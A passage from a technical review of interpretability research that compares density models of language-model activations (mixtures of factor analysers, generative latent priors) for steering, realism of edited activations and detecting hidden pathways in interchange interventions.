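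These MFAs were also much smaller and more specialised than the ones fitted to The Pile. Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for the city facts and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best combination of settings on the validation data. In prompts about cities, continents may well be a main source of variation, so an MFA with 50 regions would very likely capture them. A general-purpose MFA would have to separate the same variable from everything else that varies in web text.

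Restricting the mask to the centres of the regions barely changes the scores for city facts in Gemma (86, 64 and 59), but lowers the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. A city's continent therefore depends on which region its activation lies in, while the multiple-choice pointer depends on the position inside a region.

Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyser, which is an MFA with one region. It matched the full MFA on the city facts but scored only 35 on multiple choice in both models. They conclude that complex variables require local regions. They may be right, but PCA also uses one global set of directions and scored 77.9 and 74.3, so the single factor analyser may have scored poorly because it had too few axes.

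Comparing results across layers gives a clue to the algorithm that no single density model could. In Gemma, the MFA's multiple-choice score rises from 36 at layer 16 to 80 at layer 17, and the scores for PCA, SAEs and the plain mask jump at the same layer. The pointer seems to become available there, at the positions tested. In Llama, the same jump occurs between layers 16 and 17. Finding out which component is responsible would require examining the layer itself.

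### Steering with density models

Steering is a looser kind of intervention, in which an experimenter edits activations to push the output towards a concept. With an SAE, this usually means adding a multiple of one feature's direction. With an MFA, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to the centre of a region:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

They gave the models the prompt "I think that" and tried 15 steering strengths for each of 250 centres or features per layer. A language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. In Gemma, the MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher at the later of the two layers, but not at the earlier one. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher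 than both the MFA and the SAEs.

The gain came from the concept ratings. Fluency was usually a little lower with MFAs, for example 0.855 for the largest MFA at Gemma's later layer, compared with 1.004 for the SAE. The rater compared each continuation with a description of the region or feature used to produce it, so the two methods were judged against different descriptions. It is easier to match a broad theme such as films than a narrow feature, which may account for some of the gain.

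When Shafran and colleagues added the centre to activations as a direction instead of moving the activations towards it, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.124. A centre is a location that activations of one kind surround, so adding it to an activation that is already far from the origin can overshoot that location.

Luo and colleagues use the GLP's noising and denoising step to repair edits made by other methods. They tested this on 500 random SAE features in Llama 8B and on vectors for three personality traits, including evil, in the instruction-tuned version. In both cases, the corrected edits expressed more of the concept at the same fluency. In one comparison on the evil trait, the corrected edit could be 50% stronger than the uncorrected one before fluency fell to the same level, 34 out of 100. The correction helps most when the steering vector is at least as long as a typical activation,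 which is when an edit is most likely to leave the region of natural activations.

Better fluency is evidence that the corrected state is realistic enough for later layers to process, but it provides little evidence about the steps those layers take. In Networks 1 and 2, every flipped state is already natural, so a GLP would have nothing to correct, yet h₁ matters in only one of them. Concept ratings are somewhat more informative because they show that the edited direction influences the output, but a direction can do this without being a variable in the network's usual computation.

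In the protein experiments of Hinjos and Urcelay, even the claim that correction makes activations realistic held only narrowly. They steered hydrophobicity, charge and stability up and down. With the GLP's correction, steering up and steering down gave clearly different results at most strengths, while without it they did so only at the strongest. A single correction made activations more typical, but the effect did not last. When they ran the finished proteins through the network from scratch after 30 rounds of rewriting, the corrected proteins' activations were no more typical than the uncorrected ones'. The proteins' predicted folding was mediocre in both groups.

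They also tried to create four structural motifs by fixing SAE features at high values. Only helices improved consistently. The feature for zinc fingers was an excellent detector, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.907. But no run that used it produced a zinc finger, so a unit that detects a concept can't necessarily be used to control it.

### Steering with flows

Two methods from 2026 replace the fixed steering vector with a learned flow. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) trains a network to move an activation in three small steps towards any concept described in words. On concepts absent from training, this method scored 1.015 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. With the 9B model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. Taking one step instead of three lowered the smaller model's score to 0.837, which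 suggests that the best path is curved.

This flow resembles a GLP but is not a density model. Jin and colleagues trained it to make the language model produce the desired text, so its edited activations need not follow the natural distribution. A method can therefore steer well without learning p(h), which makes a steering score a poor measure of how well a method has learned p(h).

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow on activations paired with written descriptions, such as "Be helpful", to learn the density of activations for each description. To edit an activation, it runs the flow partway back towards noise under the original description, then forwards again under a new one.

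This is similar to the counterfactual procedure described above, with the noise as the latent variable. In one dimension, suppose that activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the first description, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 under the second. Running the flow all the way back to noise under the first description, then forward under the second, turns an activation of 0.5 into 4, because both values lie half a standard deviation above their means. The flow preserves what is specific to the activation and changes what depends on the description. Across three language models, Shi and colleagues' method had the highest scores for eliciting personality traits, using one flow per model instead of a separate vector for each trait.

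### How networks treat synthetic activations

Another test of a density model is to sample activations from it, put them into the network and check whether the network responds to them as it does to real ones. Researchers have run this test with simpler synthetic activations.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) made synthetic activations by replacing each SAE feature active in a real activation with another feature. In the simpler version, each new feature was about as common as the one it replaced. In the structured version, it also had a similar angle to the strongest feature as the one it replaced. For comparison, the paper also sampled random activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

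They first moved a real activation towards each kind of target in small steps and recorded the step at which the network's final layer changed fastest. That step averaged 41 for real targets, 43 for structured ones, 50 for the simpler version and 52 for Gaussian ones. By this measure, the structured activations were almost as good as real ones.

They then started from each kind of activation and moved in a random direction. Real activations lie on plateaus, where a small change hardly affects the final layer. The plateaus around the structured activations were no flatter than those around Gaussian samples. The experiment covers a single early layer of a small model, but it shows that synthetic activations can pass one test of realism and fail another.

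*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers compared real activations with Gaussian samples and with shuffled activations, in which every entry comes from a different real activation. Real activations usually grow in length as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrink. At the best layer, this growth alone separated real from Gaussian activations with an AUC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

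The Gaussian samples would have an almost perfect Fréchet distance, yet the network processes them differently from real activations. Measuring length growth and plateaus on samples from a GLP or an MFA would be a much better test and would need no new methods. Finlayson and colleagues tested only the simpler kinds of sample.

They also found that synthetic activations behave more like real ones after passing through several layers, and interpret this as error correction by the network. If they are right, fluent output is weaker evidence that an edit was realistic, because later layers may have repaired an unnatural one.

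The same study traced paths between pairs of real activations and measured how strongly the layers stretch each part of the path. Real activations lie in separate basins, where the layers pull nearby points together, with a ridge of strong stretching between basins. Pairs of synthetic activations generally share a basin. English, Chinese and Greek text each have their own basin along the directions that connect the three languages. Choosing the steering strength for each token so that an English activation landed at the bottom of the next basin made the model's next token Chinese 77.9% of the time on web text, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength.

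These basins resemble the regions of an MFA, but an MFA region is where activations are common, while a basin is where later layers respond similarly to different activations. If the two coincided, that would be good evidence that density models find divisions the network itself makes. One could check this by testing whether ridges run between neighbouring MFA regions.

To judge whether a synthetic activation is realistic, it is more useful to test whether the network responds to it as it does to real activations than to require that some prompt produce it exactly. A network with a limited context has only finitely many prompts, and a sample from any continuous distribution misses a finite set of points with probability one. Every sample from a GLP or an MFA would therefore fail the stricter test, however good the density model. Steered activations can fail it too. *Steered LLM Activations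 are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely takes activations outside the set that prompts can produce, and extends the argument to steering vectors computed from real activations.

### Why a good fit doesn't determine the latents

The counterfactual procedure relies on changing one latent, which isn't a well-defined operation for many density models. Suppose activations have two entries and follow a standard Gaussian, which is unchanged by rotation about the origin. One model uses the horizontal and vertical axes as latents, and another uses the same axes rotated by 45°. Both models give every activation the same density, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

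Now take the activation h = (1, 0) and set the first latent to zero.

| Latent axes | Latents of h | Activation after the first becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 1 and 0 | (0, 0) |
| Rotated by 45° | 0.71 and −0.71 | (0.5, −0.5) |

If the network outputs the first entry of h, the output falls from 1 to 0 in the first case and from 1 to 0.5 in the second. Both results correctly describe what the network does with those states, but "the effect of the first latent" is 1 or 0.5 depending on an arbitrary choice of axes.

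Rotating the latent factors in any region of an MFA leaves its density unchanged. In a GLP, the latent is Gaussian noise, and rotating it before sampling also leaves the distribution of samples unchanged. Training produces one of these equivalent versions, but the others fit the activations equally well. Similarly, one flow preserves the half standard deviation in an edit, but with many dimensions, another flow could fit both distributions equally well and preserve something else.

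Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that any set of two or more independent latents can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. A model built on the mixed latents therefore fits the data as well as one built on the original latents.

The choice of axes has no effect if a researcher swaps all ten coordinates of an MFA region at once, and the result that region centres are enough for continents doesn't depend on it either. However, the way an MFA divides activations into regions depends in practice on where training starts. When Shafran and colleagues started from randomly chosen activations instead of K-means centres, the average distance between the final centres was 144 instead of 108. They judged the K-means solution better because it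 fitted the activations more closely.

Extra information, such as an assumption about the latents, can remove the ambiguity. If the latents are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the activation is a linear mixture of them, independent component analysis can recover each latent's direction, though not its order, sign or scale. This works for the small AND network. When all four inputs are equally likely, its hidden states are the corners of a square tilted by 20°, and the coordinates are independent only along the square's sides. An unsupervised method could therefore find x₁ and x₂, which are also the variables the network uses. This method would no longer be reliable if the two inputs were correlated.

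For non-linear mixtures, observing a second variable can make the latents identifiable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in 2020 that this holds, up to simple transformations, if the latents are independent given that variable and their distribution changes enough with it. For a language model, the variable might be the topic or language of the text. Such a method recovers the factors that vary in the data, which may not be the ones the network uses in its computation.

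Interventions on the network can distinguish between pairs of axes that the density treats alike. In the example of the round cloud, changing the vertical latent never affects the output, and changing the horizontal one always does. With the rotated axes, both latents affect it. A researcher who prefers the description with the fewest effects can therefore choose the first pair. DAS and the supervised masks on MIB also use interventions, selecting directions by what happens to the output after a swap.

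## Whether realistic interventions reveal the mechanism the network normally uses

After a swap, the network can also produce the right output through a route it doesn't normally use. Common edits often create activations that the network would never produce by itself. Density models seem to offer some protection, because later layers should process an edited activation in the usual way if the network could have produced it.

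### How edits leave the natural distribution

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues show that exchanging a single entry between two natural activations can produce an activation outside the region that natural activations occupy. Suppose this region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain the result of every such exchange between their points.

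The proof addresses which activations are possible, not how often an exchange goes wrong. If the entries are statistically independent, exchanging one of them produces another sample from the same distribution. An MFA assumes that the latents within a region are independent, so under that assumption it is safe to swap one latent between two activations in the same region. The assumption does not guarantee that swaps between regions are safe.

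Grant and colleagues also compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods. These were mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups), SAE reconstruction, and a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

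Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next weight matrix W ignores a direction v, then Wv = 0 and W(h + v) = Wh, so moving h along v changes nothing later on, however unusual the result. Divergence becomes pernicious, in the paper's terms, when it sets off a hidden pathway, a route through the network that is silent on natural inputs. In the paper's example, an activation with four entries feeds three units:

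unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if their sum is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activations should turn them into class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
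|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on, so it reveals nothing about how the network recognises class A. Such an edit can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the example, the edited activation still gives "class A" in most contexts, but in others it switches the network to a third class, which no natural activation would do there.

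One remedy in the paper is to move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In this example, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which turns unit 3 off and brings the sum down to zero. But the mixture isn't natural either, since it lies halfway between the only two activations that class A has. A density model has an advantage because it would assign a low density to the gap between those two activations.

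Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty for DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the edited activation should have, and penalise the edited activation for differing from this average in position or direction. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to new classes. The penalty depends on the hypothesised algorithm, which determines which natural activations to average. The researchers also stress that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

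### A natural activation in the wrong run

Even an edit that is perfectly natural at its own site can set off a hidden pathway. Suppose two sites hold the numbers a and b, which on every natural input are either both +1 or both −1, and the network computes

y = b + 2·ReLU(a − b − 1) − 2·ReLU(b − a − 1)

On natural inputs, a equals b, so both ReLU terms are zero and the network copies b to the output. If we patch a = +1 from another run into a run with a = b = −1, the first ReLU term becomes 1 and the output is −1 + 2 = +1. The reverse patch gives −1. A researcher who believes that the network copies a would therefore find an interchange accuracy of 100%, even though the network copies b on natural inputs.

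Both values of a are common, so a perfect density model of that site would not flag the patch. A density model of the two sites together would flag it, because +1 and −1 never occur in the same run. The GLP and the MFA each model one activation at a time, so they can't detect this kind of mismatch.

Changing a changes the output, so the causal claim "a can control y" is true, and only the claim about the usual mechanism is false. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that the harm of a divergence depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support.

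### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute about DAS concerned hidden pathways. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can create an "interpretability illusion". In their simplest example, a network maps its input x to the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input.

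Suppose a researcher patches the sum of h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch raises both entries equally until their sum is 5, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the sum stored the input. But h₃, the entry that normally carries the signal, still has its old value. The sum differs between the runs because of h₁, which the output ignores, and the patch changes the output through h₂, which is normally dormant.

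Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that stores which name came first, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching a direction in one MLP reduced the preference by 46.7%. Patching only the part of this direction that the MLP's output weights read reduced it by 13.5%, and patching the MLP's entire activation slightly increased it. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually favoured the other name, and patching only the part that later attention heads read still reduced it by 127.5%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the longer version of the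 paper, reports that the illusion is slightly stronger with subspaces of 100 dimensions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that these results are facts about the geometry of activations, and that the test for illusions would also reject correct explanations. They return to the small network and patch h₃, which both sides agree carries the signal, from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1. The output is 5, as it should be. When they patch only the part of this direction that the output weights read, the output is 1.8, so the test would classify the network's real mechanism as an illusion.

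This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. The part the weights read is a vector of length 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1, as one would when patching along a direction, brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then also passes the test, because this network's output weights read only one direction. So the small network can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights can read hundreds of directions.

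The reply is more convincing about the experiments. The MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and Wu and colleagues would call 4% a failed search. A 46.7% reduction in the preference for the right name doesn't have to change any answers. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues did change answers in a second experiment, on facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

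The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found the name variable in the residual stream, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything from earlier layers passes through it, and Wu and colleagues recommend checking for high accuracy on new examples. Neither paper shows that these precautions are enough when a hidden pathway is available.

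### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS searches only for linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if DAS could use any reversible map, it could match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes, among other things, that at each layer, different inputs produce different activations and some activation produces each possible output. Each activation therefore determines its input, and so the value that the algorithm's variable should have. A flexible enough map can encode that value and send every swapped combination to an activation that produces the required output.

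Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name task in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest model's own ability to do the task. The researchers are inclined to see this as support for linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

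A GLP also defines a flexible, reversible map from activations to noise. The theorem is less of a concern for this map, because it is trained on the activations alone, without an algorithm's predictions. The concern would return if a researcher then trained a second flexible map to find the algorithm's variables in the noise.

Restricting the map doesn't remove every problem. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps but points out that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs and ignores the algorithm's mechanisms. Two networks can therefore get the same score even if one uses the proposed mechanism and the other uses a hidden pathway.

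### Planting hidden pathways

To measure how often this happens, researchers need networks in which they know which edits succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such networks by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. In the gender task, the models continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, they continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are".

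Each planted unit takes the input x of an MLP in a layer after the edited site and computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction and b is slightly larger than u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can push the model towards one of the answers.

In three versions of the benchmark, this activity is visible in single units. The pathway consists of new units in one version, and in the other two it drives either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual range. In the fourth version, the pathway acts through 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen labeled each successful edit by repeating it with the pathways switched off. If the edit then failed, it had originally succeeded through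 the wrong mechanism.

They then asked whether the distance between an edited activation and natural ones reveals these cases. They report the AUROC (called AUC in the probing experiments), which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success lies farther from the natural activations than a random genuine success. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes lie at distances 2 and 4, and three genuine ones at 3, 5 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success is farther away in only one of the six possible pairs (4 versus 3), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17. A value below 0.5 (chance) means that wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie closer to the natural activations than genuine ones.

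The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and both tasks.

| Score | Pathway visible in single units | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a local PCA of natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Downstream test, clamping neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
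| Downstream test, projecting first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway. Trusting edits that stayed close to natural activations would have favoured the misleading ones. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the decision, whereas genuine successes often need larger changes. The result may partly depend on their mix of interventions, which included patches at up to five times the normal strength.

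The distances have some use. When Liu and Chen included failed edits and looked for any decision that depended mostly on a planted pathway, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But it fails on successful edits, from which researchers draw their conclusions.

Mahalanobis distance is the closest of these scores to a density model, because it ranks activations as a single Gaussian density would. It did fairly well in GPT-2 (0.60 to 0.82) and no better than chance in Qwen (0.28 to 0.50). A mixture such as an MFA, or a diffusion model such as a GLP, could describe the natural activations much better than one Gaussian, so this result doesn't show how well either would do.

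### Testing downstream

The downstream test in the table is Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). Suppose an edit makes the model prefer "she" to "he" by a margin of 4. The researcher records the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that end in "she", then repeats the edited run and clamps every neuron to its range. If the margin falls to 1 and a typical natural margin is 3, then

HPC = (4 − 1) / 3 = 1

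So the decision depended on unusual activity whose effect equaled one full natural margin. Harmless divergence scores zero because it never affects the later neurons. The test needs natural prompts and the network, but no labels showing which edits used a hidden pathway.

When the pathway was visible in single units, HPC distinguished successes that used the wrong mechanism from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. For pathways made of new units, this is only a sanity check, because clamping those units to their natural value of zero is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. When every neuron stayed in range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. When Liu and Chen first projected the later activations onto a local PCA of their 30 nearest natural neighbours, the AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in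 Qwen. On the gender task, it was still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

Like an MFA, the projection replaces an activation with a nearby point that a few local directions can describe. Descriptions of natural activations therefore seem more useful some layers after the edit than at the site of the edit. By then the network has combined the edited activation with others from the same run, so an unusual combination may be detectable.

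### DAS and the easiest route

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted, hidden pathways. For the three versions visible in single units, the table gives the share of DAS's successes that depended mostly on a planted pathway.

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
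| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In GPT-2, DAS changed the answer as intended on 87% to 91% of new gender prompts, but nearly all of these successes used the wrong mechanism. This result bears on the dispute over subspace patching because it occurred even though the edits were linear and in the residual stream, and Liu and Chen tested them on prompt pairs that DAS had not seen. These precautions didn't help because DAS selects the direction that changes the output most reliably, whichever mechanism it uses. On agreement in GPT-2, DAS mostly did not use the wrong pathways, presumably because the model's own signal was easy to use.

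A restricted version of DAS could not use the 32 main directions of variation at the site or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts, and at least three quarters of these successes depended on planted pathways.

An on-manifold constraint helped when Liu and Chen applied it downstream. In GPT-2, they penalised DAS for moving later MLP activations away from the subspace they occupy in natural runs with the intended answer. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So DAS could find the natural mechanism, but rarely did without the penalty. Keeping later activations close to natural ones wasn't enough when DAS was restricted so that it couldn't reach the natural mechanism. In that case,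 92–100% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen ran the same kinds of intervention on the original models and counted successes with an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS that excluded only one main direction and the usual DAS direction succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. The natural signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

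Qwen was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes (32%) had an HPC above 1 when one main direction was excluded, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when four were excluded and 2 of 55 when 32 were. All of these cases came from edits at the final token and involved normally active neurons that the edit had driven outside their range. These successes may have used the wrong mechanism, but this is unconfirmed because the true mechanism is unknown and later layers may respond to the clamping itself. The edits also lay 2.5 to 7 times farther from natural activations than full patches at the same site, so a density model might have flagged them.

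The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons went outside their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions.

### A direct test for density models

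Luo and colleagues' correction of steered activations also operates at the site of the edit, so Liu and Chen group it with the distance measures. But Liu and Chen tested neither a GLP nor an MFA, and the failure of simpler distances doesn't mean that a learned density must fail too.

The planted pathways lie in layers after the edited site, so adding them doesn't change any activation at that site. The density p(h) is therefore exactly the same with and without them, and any given edit gets the same score in both networks, however well the density model fits. A density model can detect hidden pathways only if unnatural activations happen to trigger them more often than natural ones do.

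This also makes the experiment less work, because researchers could plant pathways in the later layers of a Llama model that already has a GLP without retraining the GLP. They could do the same for an MFA. They would first have to check that the pathways are inactive on FineWeb or The Pile as well as on the benchmark prompts, since a unit that is active on ordinary web text doesn't count as a hidden pathway for these density models. They could then compute the AUROC of the GLP's denoising error and of the MFA's density among successful edits, and compare both with that of nearest-neighbour distance.

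Testing the GLP's correction would be just as important. For each successful edit, the researchers would add noise to the edited activation, denoise it with the GLP, and run the network with the pathways on and off. The baseline would be denoised but unedited activations. If the correction works, most edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism should stop working, and most that succeeded through the mechanism the network normally uses should still work. If both kinds stop working, the GLP has merely undone the edits.

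The most promising variant would fit the density model to later activations, separately for each answer, and use it in HPC instead of the local PCA. The hardest test would be the pathways that keep every neuron within its range, because detecting them requires knowing which combinations of values are natural, which a density model is trained to learn.

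## Adding weights and connections between layers to the model of activations

A density model has to cover more than one site in the network to describe a computation. The smallest addition is a second layer of recorded activations.

### Joint models of several layers

Let h₁ be the activations at all positions of one layer, and h₂ the activations at all positions of the next. Their joint distribution has two factors:

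p(h₁, h₂) = p(h₁) · p(h₂ given h₁)

Only the first factor depends on the corpus, because an ordinary network computes h₂ as a fixed function f of h₁. A perfect conditional model would therefore return f(h₁) for every h₁ in the corpus.

Such a model still doesn't determine which steps the layer takes. Suppose h₁ is a single number x and the layer computes |x|. It could do this with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), or by adding one neuron's output to the residual stream, as x + 2·ReLU(−x). Both versions produce the same input-output pairs on any corpus. If x is positive in every recorded run, a layer that copies x also produces the same pairs, so the conditional model gives no grounds for predicting the output at x = −3.

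In a transformer, h₁ has to include the activations at every position. The same vector at "is" can lead to different vectors in the next layer, because attention brings in information from other tokens. A model of two layers at one position would capture this variation but not its source.

The multi-layer GLP of Luo and colleagues doesn't model the second factor, because it learns each layer's distribution separately. Suppose layer 7 holds a sign, with plus and minus equally common, and layer 8 either always copies it or always reverses it. Layer 8 has the same distribution in both cases, so a perfect multi-layer GLP would also be the same. To capture the difference, the GLP would have to generate the two layers together, or receive one as input while generating the other.

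Anyone with the weights can already compute f by running the layer, so a fitted copy is useful only if it is easier to understand than the original. Several methods related to the SAE are designed to produce such a copy.

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input x. It computes a = ReLU(Ex + b), where a has many entries but few are active at once, and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − (Da + c)‖² + a penalty on active entries

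Each entry of a, called a latent, reads from one direction and writes to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also write to later layers. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers, so a concept that persists through the network needs only one latent. An end-to-end SAE rebuilds the activation at one site. During training, the remaining layers run on the rebuilt activation, and the loss penalises changes in the network's final output. This training favours leaving out directions that later layers don't use.

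The Apollo researchers who distinguished features of the activations from features of the model see these methods as steps in the right direction, but doubt that the standard version of any public method handles all of their counterexamples. A commenter on their post explained why with the example of an MLP that rotates a plane. Four numbers specify the rotation, which doesn't depend on the complicated curve that the inputs happen to lie on. A transcoder might cut the curve into hundreds of segments and learn where the MLP sends each one. Its predictions would be accurate on the curve, but the segments wouldn't correspond to anything in the MLP.

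Another commenter suggested using gradients. In Apollo's example of ten neurons that approximate x², PCA on the activations misses the one direction that affects the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the neurons is the vector of output weights, so it reveals this direction. In a deep network, however, the gradient varies with the input, so researchers would have to find a pattern across many gradients. One of the Apollo researchers had tried optimising related quantities for sparsity and found the training brittle.

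### Distributions deduced from the weights

Instead of recording activations, researchers can calculate their distribution from the weights and an assumed distribution of inputs. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[ReLU(x)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ is the probability below a given point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean output is 0.399. If the mean of x moves to 1, the formula gives 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. A density model of the old outputs describes a spike at zero and half of a bell curve. It contains neither x nor the ReLU, so it can't predict the new mean, and someone would have to record new outputs and fit it again. The formula also predicts the effect of editing a weight. Doubling the weight on x makes σ = 2 and, with μ = 0, raises the mean output to 0.798.

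With several neurons, the calculation has to include how they vary together. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x standard Gaussian, and let the next neuron compute ReLU(a − b). Since a − b is just x, the mean output is again 0.399. Treating a and b as independent, and their difference as Gaussian, gives 0.329. Including their covariance of −0.16 raises the variance of a − b from 0.68 to 1, which gives the correct mean. But covariances aren't always enough. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the Gaussian calculation gives 0.153 even with the covariance included, while the true mean is 0.167, because a + b = |x| doesn't have a Gaussian distribution.

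The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned this kind of calculation into a general method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. Higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method carries the cumulants through each matrix multiplication exactly and through each nonlinear function approximately.

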